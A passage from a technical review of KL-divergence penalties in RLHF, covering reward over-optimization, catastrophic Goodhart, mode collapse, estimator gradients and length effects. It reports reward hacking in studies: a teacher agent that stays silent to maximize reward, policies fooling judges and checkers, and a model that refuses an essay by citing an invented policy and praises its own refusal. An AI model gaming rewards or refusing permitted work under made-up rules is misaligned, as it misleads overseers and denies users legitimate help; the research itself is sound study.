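| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The reward was clearly wrong, since a good teacher doesn't maximize the student's total sentiment score. The experiment tests whether keeping the agent close to Mixtral would contain the damage. If an agent always behaves in a way that the reference model does with probability p, the KL divergence is −log p. A limit of 10 nats can therefore allow behavior that Mixtral would show in one conversation out of 22,000, and a limit of 20 nats can allow behavior it would show in one out of 485 million. The researchers consider it implausible that even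 one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from the people Mixtral imitates. Their guess about the data is reasonable, but they didn't measure it.

### Why total KL matters

The agent could stay silent with only a small KL penalty because most of the penalty came from the first few silences. Language models tend to continue patterns, so after a few empty lines Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to another. For example, suppose the reference model gives the first silence a probability of 0.001, the second 0.1, the third 0.6 and each later one 0.99. The first three add 6.9, 2.3 and 0.5 nats to the penalty, and each later one adds 0.01. The total is 9.9 nats for twenty silences and 10.1 for forty.

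If twenty silences fill 256 tokens, the average KL divergence is about 0.039 nats per token. With forty in 512 tokens, it falls to 0.020, although the teacher is just as silent and the conversation is twice as long. A developer who tracked only this average would think the second agent had stayed closer to the reference model. A fixed limit per token has the opposite problem because it allows more total divergence in longer conversations. A limit of 0.04 nats per token allows about 10 nats over 256 tokens and 40 over 1,000.

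The researchers tested this by retraining their agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL available per token. The share of empty lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20 nats. They therefore advise developers to consider the total KL.

This evidence comes from very few runs, three with the larger budget and four with the smaller one. The researchers discarded one of the four because that agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others, so the results show what happens when optimization succeeds but not how often it does. The agent was simple, with a single trained layer that took Mixtral's internal activity as input and chose the next token. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. They also note that silence is simple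 for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that reward-maximizing behavior is usually simple. It does support the narrower claim that reinforcement learning can, with little KL divergence, push an imitator into a simple pattern that the people it imitates would rarely follow.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A KL penalty can also fail because of errors in the reward. Suppose the reference model writes a certain response with probability 0.000001, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1,000. If the policy writes it with probability 0.01 instead, and all other responses become slightly less likely in proportion, the KL divergence is

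0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

The average reward rises by about 10. The penalty outweighs this gain only if its strength β is above about 120. Yet the policy behaves like the reference model 99 percent of the time, so its answers are no more useful than before.

An even rarer response can add more to the average reward per nat of KL divergence. If the reward is 1,000,000 and the probability is one in a billion, raising that probability to just 0.00001 adds 10 to the average reward and only 0.00008 nats of divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can exceed any given average reward while staying within any KL limit above zero. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the heavy tail comes from errors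 and not from true quality, such a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. The paper calls this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

With a light tail, extreme rewards are too rare to exploit cheaply. If a reward of 1,000 had a probability of e^(−1000), raising it to 0.01 would cost 9.9 nats instead of 0.08. An inequality that Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use for another purpose helps explain the difference. For any λ > 0,

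average error under π ≤ (1/λ)·[KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref(e^(λ·error))],

where E_ref is the average over the reference model's responses. If errors on those responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ gives a limit of σ·√(2·KL). The average error is then at most one standard deviation at 0.5 nats and about 4.5 at 10 nats. For heavy-tailed errors, the second term is infinite, so the inequality doesn't limit anything.

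Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their rewards appeared light-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, although its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so unlikely that writing it 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

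Catastrophic Goodhart therefore doesn't seem to describe those reward models, though sampling can easily miss a tail that begins far enough out, and future rewards may be different. Developers can rule out this failure by capping the reward. But a light tail doesn't guarantee a good result. The researchers' proof that a weak KL penalty then leads to high true quality also assumes that the reward model's errors are independent of quality, which they think is false in practice. They argue that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

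### A way of stopping early

Reward over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls, is common even without extreme errors. The standard early experiment is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people, trained policies on less accurate proxies, and tracked both scores as the policies moved away from their starting point. The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

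R(d) = d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL,

and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain is back to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is e times as far. A policy therefore loses everything it gained by the time its KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times what it was at the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's win rates stand in for the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic curve. This result is consistent with the decline in win rate that Chen and colleagues saw late in a DPO run.

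Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. The strength didn't change the gold score at a given KL distance, so the penalty only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, and the researchers turned it off for their other reinforcement learning experiments. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), still discouraged large departures from a recent version of the policy. This seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty, but they didn't know why.

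Stopping early can still be useful, since developers can't see the true curve and may not know when to stop. But a penalty that works this way doesn't steer the policy toward more human-like behavior.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

More recent experiments differ on how much the penalty helps. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, a method that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. The reward came from a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave a score without reasoning first. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, labeled the judge's training data and served as the gold standard. Reward hacking, in which the policy gets high scores from the judge without doing what the judge is supposed to measure, occurred at every KL weight tried (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

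All the judge's scores were between 0 and 9, so the reward had no heavy tail and catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense was impossible. The KL penalty still didn't prevent reward hacking.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, found a large benefit. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO to summarize Reddit posts and had a separate model compare its summaries with human ones. They used both an ordinary reward model and a "pessimistic" one, which they had fine-tuned to give low scores to its own favorite responses unless the preference data supported high ones:

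| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL with penalty | KL without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 9.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 11.6 | 114.0 |

The model won 25.6 percent of comparisons before reinforcement learning. Training with the ordinary reward clearly improved this win rate when the KL penalty was included, but the win rate collapsed without it. The penalty lowered the win rate by almost 5 points with the pessimistic reward.

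These findings could both fit a gold-score curve that rises and then falls. Xu and colleagues compared finished policies, one of which had moved about 20 times as far as the other in KL, while Liu and colleagues followed the gold score through training and found that hacking eventually set in. On such a curve, a strong enough penalty would hold the policy near the peak, while a weaker one would only slow its decline. To find out whether the penalty did more than stop the policy early, Xu and colleagues would have needed to compare the penalized policy with an unpenalized one saved at around 9 nats.

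The KL weights aren't comparable across the two experiments either. GRPO divides each response's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, so a small difference in score can change the policy as much as a large one. A weight of 0.1 may therefore be weak in GRPO even if it is strong in PPO. The models, tasks and judges also differed, and neither experiment isolated these factors.

KL distance is also a poor measure of how sensible a model's behavior is. Xu and colleagues' pessimistic policy was 114 nats from its reference model, yet its summaries did about as well as those of the policy at 9 nats. The silent teacher was only 20 nats from its reference model.

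In other comparisons, the penalty helps but isn't the best option. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) penalized a change in the total size of the activations passing through a model's final layer. On requests for help, GPT-4 preferred their version of Llama3-8B to one trained with plain PPO in 76 percent of comparisons and the PPO version in 7 percent. Against PPO with a KL penalty, the figures were 59 and 11 percent, which suggests, indirectly, that the KL penalty closed part of the gap. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty works "decently well", but that penalizing large gradients works better, especially when the reward model is weak.

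### Stricter penalties and pessimistic imitators

One proposal is to replace KL with a divergence that charges more for making rare responses common. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence,

D(π ‖ π_ref) = ½·Σ (π(y) − π_ref(y))²/π_ref(y).

Raising a response's probability from 0.000001 to 0.01 gives a chi-squared divergence of 50, compared with a KL divergence of 0.08. The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of how many times more likely the response becomes, while the chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to that ratio.

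The stricter chi-squared penalty also lets developers use what they usually know about a reward model, which is its accuracy on the reference model's responses. If the variance of its error on those responses is v, moving to the new policy can raise the average error by at most √(2·D·v). A KL limit doesn't guarantee a bound from the variance alone. The chi-squared guarantee fails if the variance is infinite, as it is for some heavy-tailed errors.

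Huang and colleagues built the chi-squared penalty into a DPO-style method, and Xu and colleagues later wrote their own version to compare with DPO. The chi-squared method won 39.2 percent of comparisons with human summaries, against 38.8 percent for DPO. On a task of writing positive movie reviews, it scored 92.8 and DPO scored 95.0. These results don't suggest a large practical advantage, at least for small models. The chi-squared penalty would have penalized the silent teacher far more heavily, but it still measures distance from the imitator, so it treats an unlikely act that people sometimes perform the same as an equally unlikely one that they never do.

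Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. A pessimistic imitator keeps several plausible models of a person and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three such models give these probabilities:

| Act | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reply | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Less common reply | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
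| Strange act | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |

The pessimistic probabilities add up to 0.90, and the imitator requests human help in the remaining 10 percent of cases. If one of the three models is correct, the imitator is never more likely than a person to take a given act. KL(π ‖ imitator) is then at least as large as KL(π ‖ H), so limiting KL(π ‖ imitator) also limits KL(π ‖ H), even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

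The guarantee depends on one of the candidate models being correct, and nobody knows how to make such an imitator practical for language models. The researchers report no experiments and are reluctant to recommend a small collection of models as a substitute when the result could be catastrophic. They also note that an agent that stays close to human behavior may never do much better than people and will sometimes have to stop and ask.

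Pessimism about the reward is easier to implement, and Xu and colleagues' results are encouraging, but it can be too cautious. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model without an explicit KL penalty and scored it with a separate reward model. When they judged each policy by its worst plausible reward, the best improvement was 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. The best improvement rose to 1.43 when they instead minimized regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy for the same plausible reward. Their method still uses KL, but only to assume larger reward errors as the policy moves away from its starting point.

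### Training without the penalty

For tasks with checkable answers, some developers have dropped the KL term. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open system for training models to reason at length, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. It omits the KL penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of thought will move far from its starting point anyway. This doesn't prove that the movement is harmless. The better reason to omit the penalty is that a rule that checks the final answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

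When a checker only accepts or rejects answers, a weak KL penalty does affect which of the highest-reward policies training favors. Suppose the base model gives a sound solution 30 percent of the time, a trick that fools the checker 10 percent of the time, and a rejected answer otherwise. Without a KL term, every mixture of sound solutions and tricks earns the maximum reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that as the KL penalty's strength approaches zero, the best policy approaches the base model restricted to accepted answers. In this example, that policy would give 75 percent sound solutions and 25 percent tricks.

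Whether staying close to the base model is desirable depends on how training would change the model without the penalty. In one experimental setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with almost no penalty reduced the share of tricks among accepted answers by about 10 percentage points. Raising β to 0.3 removed that improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. In another setting, training with GRPO raised the share of tricks by 66 percentage points, so staying closer to the base model's mixture should have helped.

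Without a reliable checker, a policy can drift into behavior that no person would show. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B without a KL penalty, using judges that reasoned before scoring. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success, one of these models refused and cited an invented policy against writing text. It then marked the end of its response and added a note praising the refusal. The researchers found this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The strategy earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, and the model scored about 90 percent on a creative writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The researchers tested KL penalties only with the judge that didn't reason, so it is unknown whether a penalty would have prevented this behavior.

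## Does a KL penalty keep a model's answers varied?

Liu and colleagues found the refusal strategy in every output they inspected, which is an extreme case of mode collapse. Mode collapse occurs when training concentrates a model's probability on one or a few of the responses that would earn a high reward. Developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep responses varied. At best, it preserves the proportions in which the reference model gives equally rewarded answers, so a good answer that was rare relative to the others stays rare. When the penalty is weak, a tiny difference in reward can eliminate all answers but one. Trained models often end up with even less variety than the penalty would allow.

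### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). Writing out the divergence and collecting everything in one average gives

−β·E[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z produces a proper probability distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes −β·KL(π ‖ π*) + β·log Z. The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore exactly π*, the formula from which DPO starts. The ratio between any two answers under it is their ratio under the reference model times e^((r₁ − r₂)/β).

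Suppose the reference model gives one acceptable answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. If both earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the split stays at 9 to 1 for every β. If the rarer answer earns 0.1 more reward, then at β = 0.1 its probability relative to the other answer's grows by a factor of e, which raises it to 0.1e/(0.9 + 0.1e), or about 23 percent. At β = 0.01 the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the rarer answer's probability rises to 99.96 percent. The two answers are equally likely only if β is close to 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046.

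GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues derive two biases from this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). First, when two answers earn the same reward, the rarer one stays rarer, whatever the value of β. This is the usual situation in mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1. Second, when rewards differ and β is small, the difference almost entirely determines which answer the model gives. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, an answer that scores 0.1 more than one that started out equally likely becomes about 10^43 times as likely.

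If a reward model happens to score one of two equally good poems 0.1 higher, a well-optimized policy will write only that one. A stronger KL penalty would keep the policy writing both, but it would also keep more of the reference model's mistakes. If half of the reference model's answers are wrong and earn 0 while the rest earn 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 is still wrong 27 percent of the time.

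### Forward and reverse KL

Many researchers explain mode collapse with the standard rule of thumb that minimizing the reverse KL used in RLHF, KL(π ‖ π_ref), concentrates the model on one mode (a peak of the distribution), while minimizing the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), makes it cover all of them.

The rule comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. Suppose the target has two separate humps and the model can only be a single bell curve. The reverse KL heavily penalizes probability where the target has almost none, so the best bell curve sits on one hump and avoids the gap. The forward KL heavily penalizes missing any part of the target, so the best curve stretches across both humps and the gap between them. If the model can also have two humps and match the target exactly, that match is the best fit under either divergence, because both are then zero.

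The rule also doesn't specify the target. In KL-regularized training, the target is π*, which may have one peak or several, depending on the rewards, the reference model and β. A policy that matches π* perfectly will therefore give varied answers only if π* is varied.

Replacing the penalty with a forward KL changes the target. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the best policy is then

β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

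where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. (This assumes that the reference model sometimes gives a highest-reward answer.) Equal rewards still leave the split at 9 to 1. When the rarer answer scores 0.1 more, its share under the two penalties is:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| 0.1 | 23.2% | 31.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 91.1% |
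| 0.001 | Over 99.99% | 99.1% |

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and much less on the direction of the KL. The table mostly supports this, but direction still matters. At β = 0.01, the lower-scoring answer keeps 8.9 percent of the probability under the forward penalty and 0.04 percent under the reverse one.

The direction of the KL may also matter before training reaches its target. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it implicitly minimizes a reverse KL to a target distribution, which concentrates the model on some of the target's high-probability regions. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that the same tendency reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds. A policy learns from its own samples, so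 if it has almost stopped giving an answer, it has few chances to learn that the answer is good. These explanations are compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, which concerns the policy that perfect optimization would produce.

### Experiments with and without the penalty

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the formula for π* to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does π*, because e^(r/β) is never zero. This is true, but the guarantee is weak. In the example at β = 0.01, a user would need about 2,400 attempts on average to see the lower-scoring answer.

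A small planning task provides better evidence that the penalty helps. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a random network of 100 points. The model first learned from example routes, then from a reward for each valid route it produced. Without a KL penalty, its routes became less varied throughout training, even after it could solve every training problem. The penalty preserved variety and helped with new problems, though it sometimes reduced accuracy.

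The decline at perfect accuracy is probably due to chance. Once every route earns the same reward, the average gradient is zero, but each batch still makes the routes it happens to contain slightly more likely. Without a penalty, nothing pulls the model back toward the routes it has stopped sampling.

Results with larger models are less favorable. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in the language SQL. They measured accuracy with a single answer and pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct. They trained on a dataset called Bird and also tested on Spider, another SQL dataset, and on six mathematics benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts per problem:

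| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Math, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no KL | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL method | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

On Bird, the reverse KL penalty recovered more than half of the pass@16 lost in unpenalized training. It made no difference on Spider, and on mathematics the model did worse with it than with no penalty. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the reverse KL's mode-seeking nature.

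The comparison doesn't isolate the direction of the KL, however. The forward KL method had the reference model attempt each training problem eight times, then applied the penalty only to problems that the reference model usually solved, using its correct answers. The method therefore also trained the model on correct answers, which could account for its advantage on Spider and mathematics. On Bird itself, the two penalties gave nearly the same pass@16.

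Pass@16 also does not measure variety directly. A model can fail all 16 attempts because they are too similar or because it has forgotten how to solve the problem. Forgetting seems the more natural explanation for a drop in pass@16 on mathematics after training on SQL.

Li and colleagues also found a conflict between preserving a range of answers and improving the most likely one. When they applied a symmetric divergence to all the training problems, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6 percent, slightly above the untrained model's score, but accuracy with a single answer fell to 57.4 percent, lower than after training without a penalty.

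### Does expected reward cause the collapse?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the penalty is a secondary matter. The average reward weights each answer by its current probability, so a common answer gets a larger push than an equally good rare one. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Then the logarithm of the ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

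p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

where p is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward.

For example, suppose a policy gives one correct answer 45 percent of the time, a second correct answer 5 percent of the time, and a wrong answer 50 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, both correct answers have a = 0.5, but the common one's push is 0.225 and the rare one's is 0.025. By the time accuracy reaches 99 percent, the rare answer's probability has fallen to 1.2 percent, and the ratio between the correct answers has grown from 9 to 1 to about 80 to 1, even though both earn the same reward.

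With a KL penalty, the optimum for the two correct answers is 9 to 1, so training that ran long enough with exact gradients would undo the drift to 80 to 1. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that the penalty merely opposes it, which is therefore too strong as a claim about the penalized objective. If β is small, though, the penalty is weak, and training may stop long before the drift is undone. Under the equation, the ratio also stays the same if every answer earns the same reward, because a is then zero for all of them. Equal rewards for correct answers lead to collapse only while the policy still makes mistakes, or through sampling noise.

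In one test, an agent moved through a grid to either of two endpoints with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The training included a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the bonus applied to whole paths, the best policy would choose all 42 paths equally often and reach the endpoint with fewer paths 17 percent of the time. GRPO found both endpoints early in training but ended up going to the one with more paths nearly every time, which the optimum alone doesn't explain.

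An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion, although they present it as support for their account. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave either number a reward of 1 if the format was correct. Across a range of β values, all but one run with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model already favored. With equal rewards, π* keeps the original model's proportions at every β, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2. The path of training, including chance, must also have affected the outcome.

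Mode collapse doesn't always happen, either. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real user prompts and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave in ten attempts. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after a similar algorithm called RLOO. With standard errors of about 0.25, these differences could easily be noise. However, a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19.

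### Rewarding rare answers

If the target is too narrow, developers can choose a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, picks a common good answer z and changes the reward of every other good answer y to

r(z) + β·log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

With equal rewards and β = 0.1, the 10 percent answer in the earlier example would get a bonus of 0.1·log 9, or 0.22, just enough to make the two answers equally likely. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA learned to give both numbers about equally often. The chat model's average number of distinct answers rose to 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one, but its answers were no more varied in meaning than after ordinary training.

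Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by how often it appears among the current samples. They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, and counted what share of those answers the trained model could produce. All runs included a KL penalty toward the original model:

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
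| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These large gains show that a KL penalty doesn't ensure good coverage of the valid answers, but they don't show whether GRPO fell short of its target or reached a target that was already narrow. Comparing the trained model's proportions with the original model's would help distinguish these possibilities. *SAGE* (2026) also changes the target, by reshaping the reference distribution in the reverse KL penalty, and reports better accuracy on difficult mathematics with both one attempt and several.

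Methods that favor rare answers depend heavily on the reward being right. In the earlier example of a trick that fools the checker, a model trained with a weak KL penalty would use the trick in 25 percent of its answers. MARA would raise that to 50 percent if the trick and the sound solution were each a single response.

### The gradient of an estimated penalty

Many programs unintentionally apply a different penalty from the one in the formula, because an estimate of the KL divergence can be right on average while its gradient is wrong. Let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled response. Three common estimates are

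K1 = −log ρ, K2 = ½(log ρ)², and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

The K1 and K3 estimators both average to the true KL divergence, but K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. A training program can subtract either estimate from each response's reward as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

The choice matters even with two answers. Suppose again that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives the first a probability p = 0.9. Leave out the task reward, set β to 1, and move p by 0.01 times the slope that the program computes on average, in the direction that should reduce the penalty:

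| Estimate and placement | Average slope | p after one step |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 | 0.878 |
| K2 in the loss | 2.20 | 0.878 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0.900 |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | 0.856 |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | 0.922 |

In the example discussed earlier, the true slope is 2.20 and K1 in the loss has no effect on average. K2 has the right slope even though its average value is wrong (0.285 instead of 0.368). K3 in the loss has the slope of the forward KL, a general result proved by Tang and Munos (2025) in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss, so many developers who meant to apply a reverse KL penalty have applied something closer to a forward one.

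Subtracting K3 from the reward moves the policy away from the reference model. K3 is never negative and is largest for answers that the policy now gives much less often than the reference model does, so it is 0.14 for the first answer and 2.39 for the second. The larger penalty discourages the second answer, which was already too rare.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 in both the reward and the loss, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward made accuracy collapse partly or completely at every β. K1 in the loss has a gradient that averages to zero, so it should have acted like no penalty, but it made some runs unstable, probably because the gradient still adds noise. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable.

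Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was about 6 percent higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's gains were 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on the sciences. Higher values of β lowered accuracy.

Tang and Munos found that the difference depends on how far the policy moves. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, the correct gradient and K3 in the loss led to similar rewards at the same KL distance. The policy stayed close to the reference model, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the reverse KL between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss made little progress.

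Another error arises over whole responses because each token affects which tokens are likely to come next. Changing a token's probability therefore also changes the divergence later in the response, but programs that differentiate a separate penalty for each token omit this effect. In the imitation experiment, including it reduced the divergence faster. K3 in the loss also no longer gives the exact gradient of a forward KL over whole responses, because the responses come from the policy rather than the reference model.

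Large training runs often learn from responses that a slightly older version of the policy wrote. None of the four combinations then has the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues still found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilized such training when it was unstable without a penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to weight the samples to make the gradient exact. Its full method beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics, but it also limited extreme sample weights and updated the reference model during training, so the corrected gradient may account for only part of the gain.

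These experiments measured accuracy and divergence, so they don't show how the choice of estimate affects variety. The two optima suggest that K3 in the loss should preserve lower-scoring answers better than a true reverse KL penalty at small β, and that neither should help a rare answer whose reward only equals that of more common ones. The optima also make it harder to interpret studies that attribute mode collapse to the reverse KL, because a program with K3 in its loss wasn't applying a reverse KL penalty.

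## How do length effects in the loss change what a model writes?

The way a loss handles length can change how much a model writes, even if nobody intended it to. Preference training can teach a model to write longer responses, because raters often choose the longer response and DPO can lower its loss just by making the model slower to stop. GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length, which discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. This division probably explains only part of the growth in reasoning models' answers, although some researchers blame it for that growth, and in some conditions it makes answers shorter.

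### Length as a stand-in for quality

Raters may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete or because it merely looks more thorough. A reward model trained on their choices can lower its loss by scoring length directly, and a mild preference among raters can then become a strong tendency in the model's writing. If the longer answer wins 60 percent of comparisons and the reward model can use only length to tell the answers apart, the best policy at β = 0.1 raises the longer answer's odds as sharply as in the earlier example of a 60 to 40 split.

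*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer answers. A reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. This also casts doubt on the evaluations, since a judge that favors long answers will rate a wordier model as better. In 2024, AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, added a correction that estimates how much length affects the judge's choices and reports the win rate expected if both answers were equally long. The correction can also take credit away from answers that are better because they cover more.

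DPO can also train a model to write longer answers, because its loss depends on each response's total log-probability, summed over tokens. Suppose a simplified model continues after each token with probability q and otherwise stops. In a response of n tokens, these choices add (n − 1)·log q + log(1 − q) to the total. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, raising q from 0.99 to 0.995 widens the gap d by 100·log(0.995/0.99), or about 0.50. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.668. The average answer doubles from 100 to 200 tokens, although the model has learned nothing about content.

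At the start of training, the push on log q equals β/2 times the average difference in length between preferred and rejected responses, so it is upward only if the preferred responses are longer on average. With enough data, the model could also learn what raters liked about the longer answers, but stopping later is a much simpler way to start lowering the loss.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues for the opposite effect, that standard DPO implicitly penalizes verbosity because longer responses have lower total log-probabilities. That would be true if the loss compared only the policy's log-probabilities. But DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so at the start of training the difference is zero for responses of any length.

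A common correction is to divide each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, as SimPO does. In the example, the same change in q then widens the gap by only 0.0035. Even if developers made β twenty times as large to offset the smaller numbers, the effect would be about a seventh of its size without normalization. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims, without giving data, that normalization reduces length gaming but can hurt instruction following, and that the version without it is more common in production. Even with normalization, a model may still learn to write at length if raters reward it.

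### How GRPO weights long and short answers

In training on problems with checkable answers, no rater compares responses, but length still enters through the formula. For each prompt, GRPO samples G responses and gives each one a reward r_i, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The response's advantage A_i is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Leaving out the optional KL penalty, GRPO maximizes the average over prompts of

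(1/G)·Σ_i (1/|y_i|)·Σ_t min(ρ_it·A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i).

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρ_it is the probability of token t in that response under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. Clipping removes any gain from moving a token's probability more than a fraction ε in the rewarded direction.

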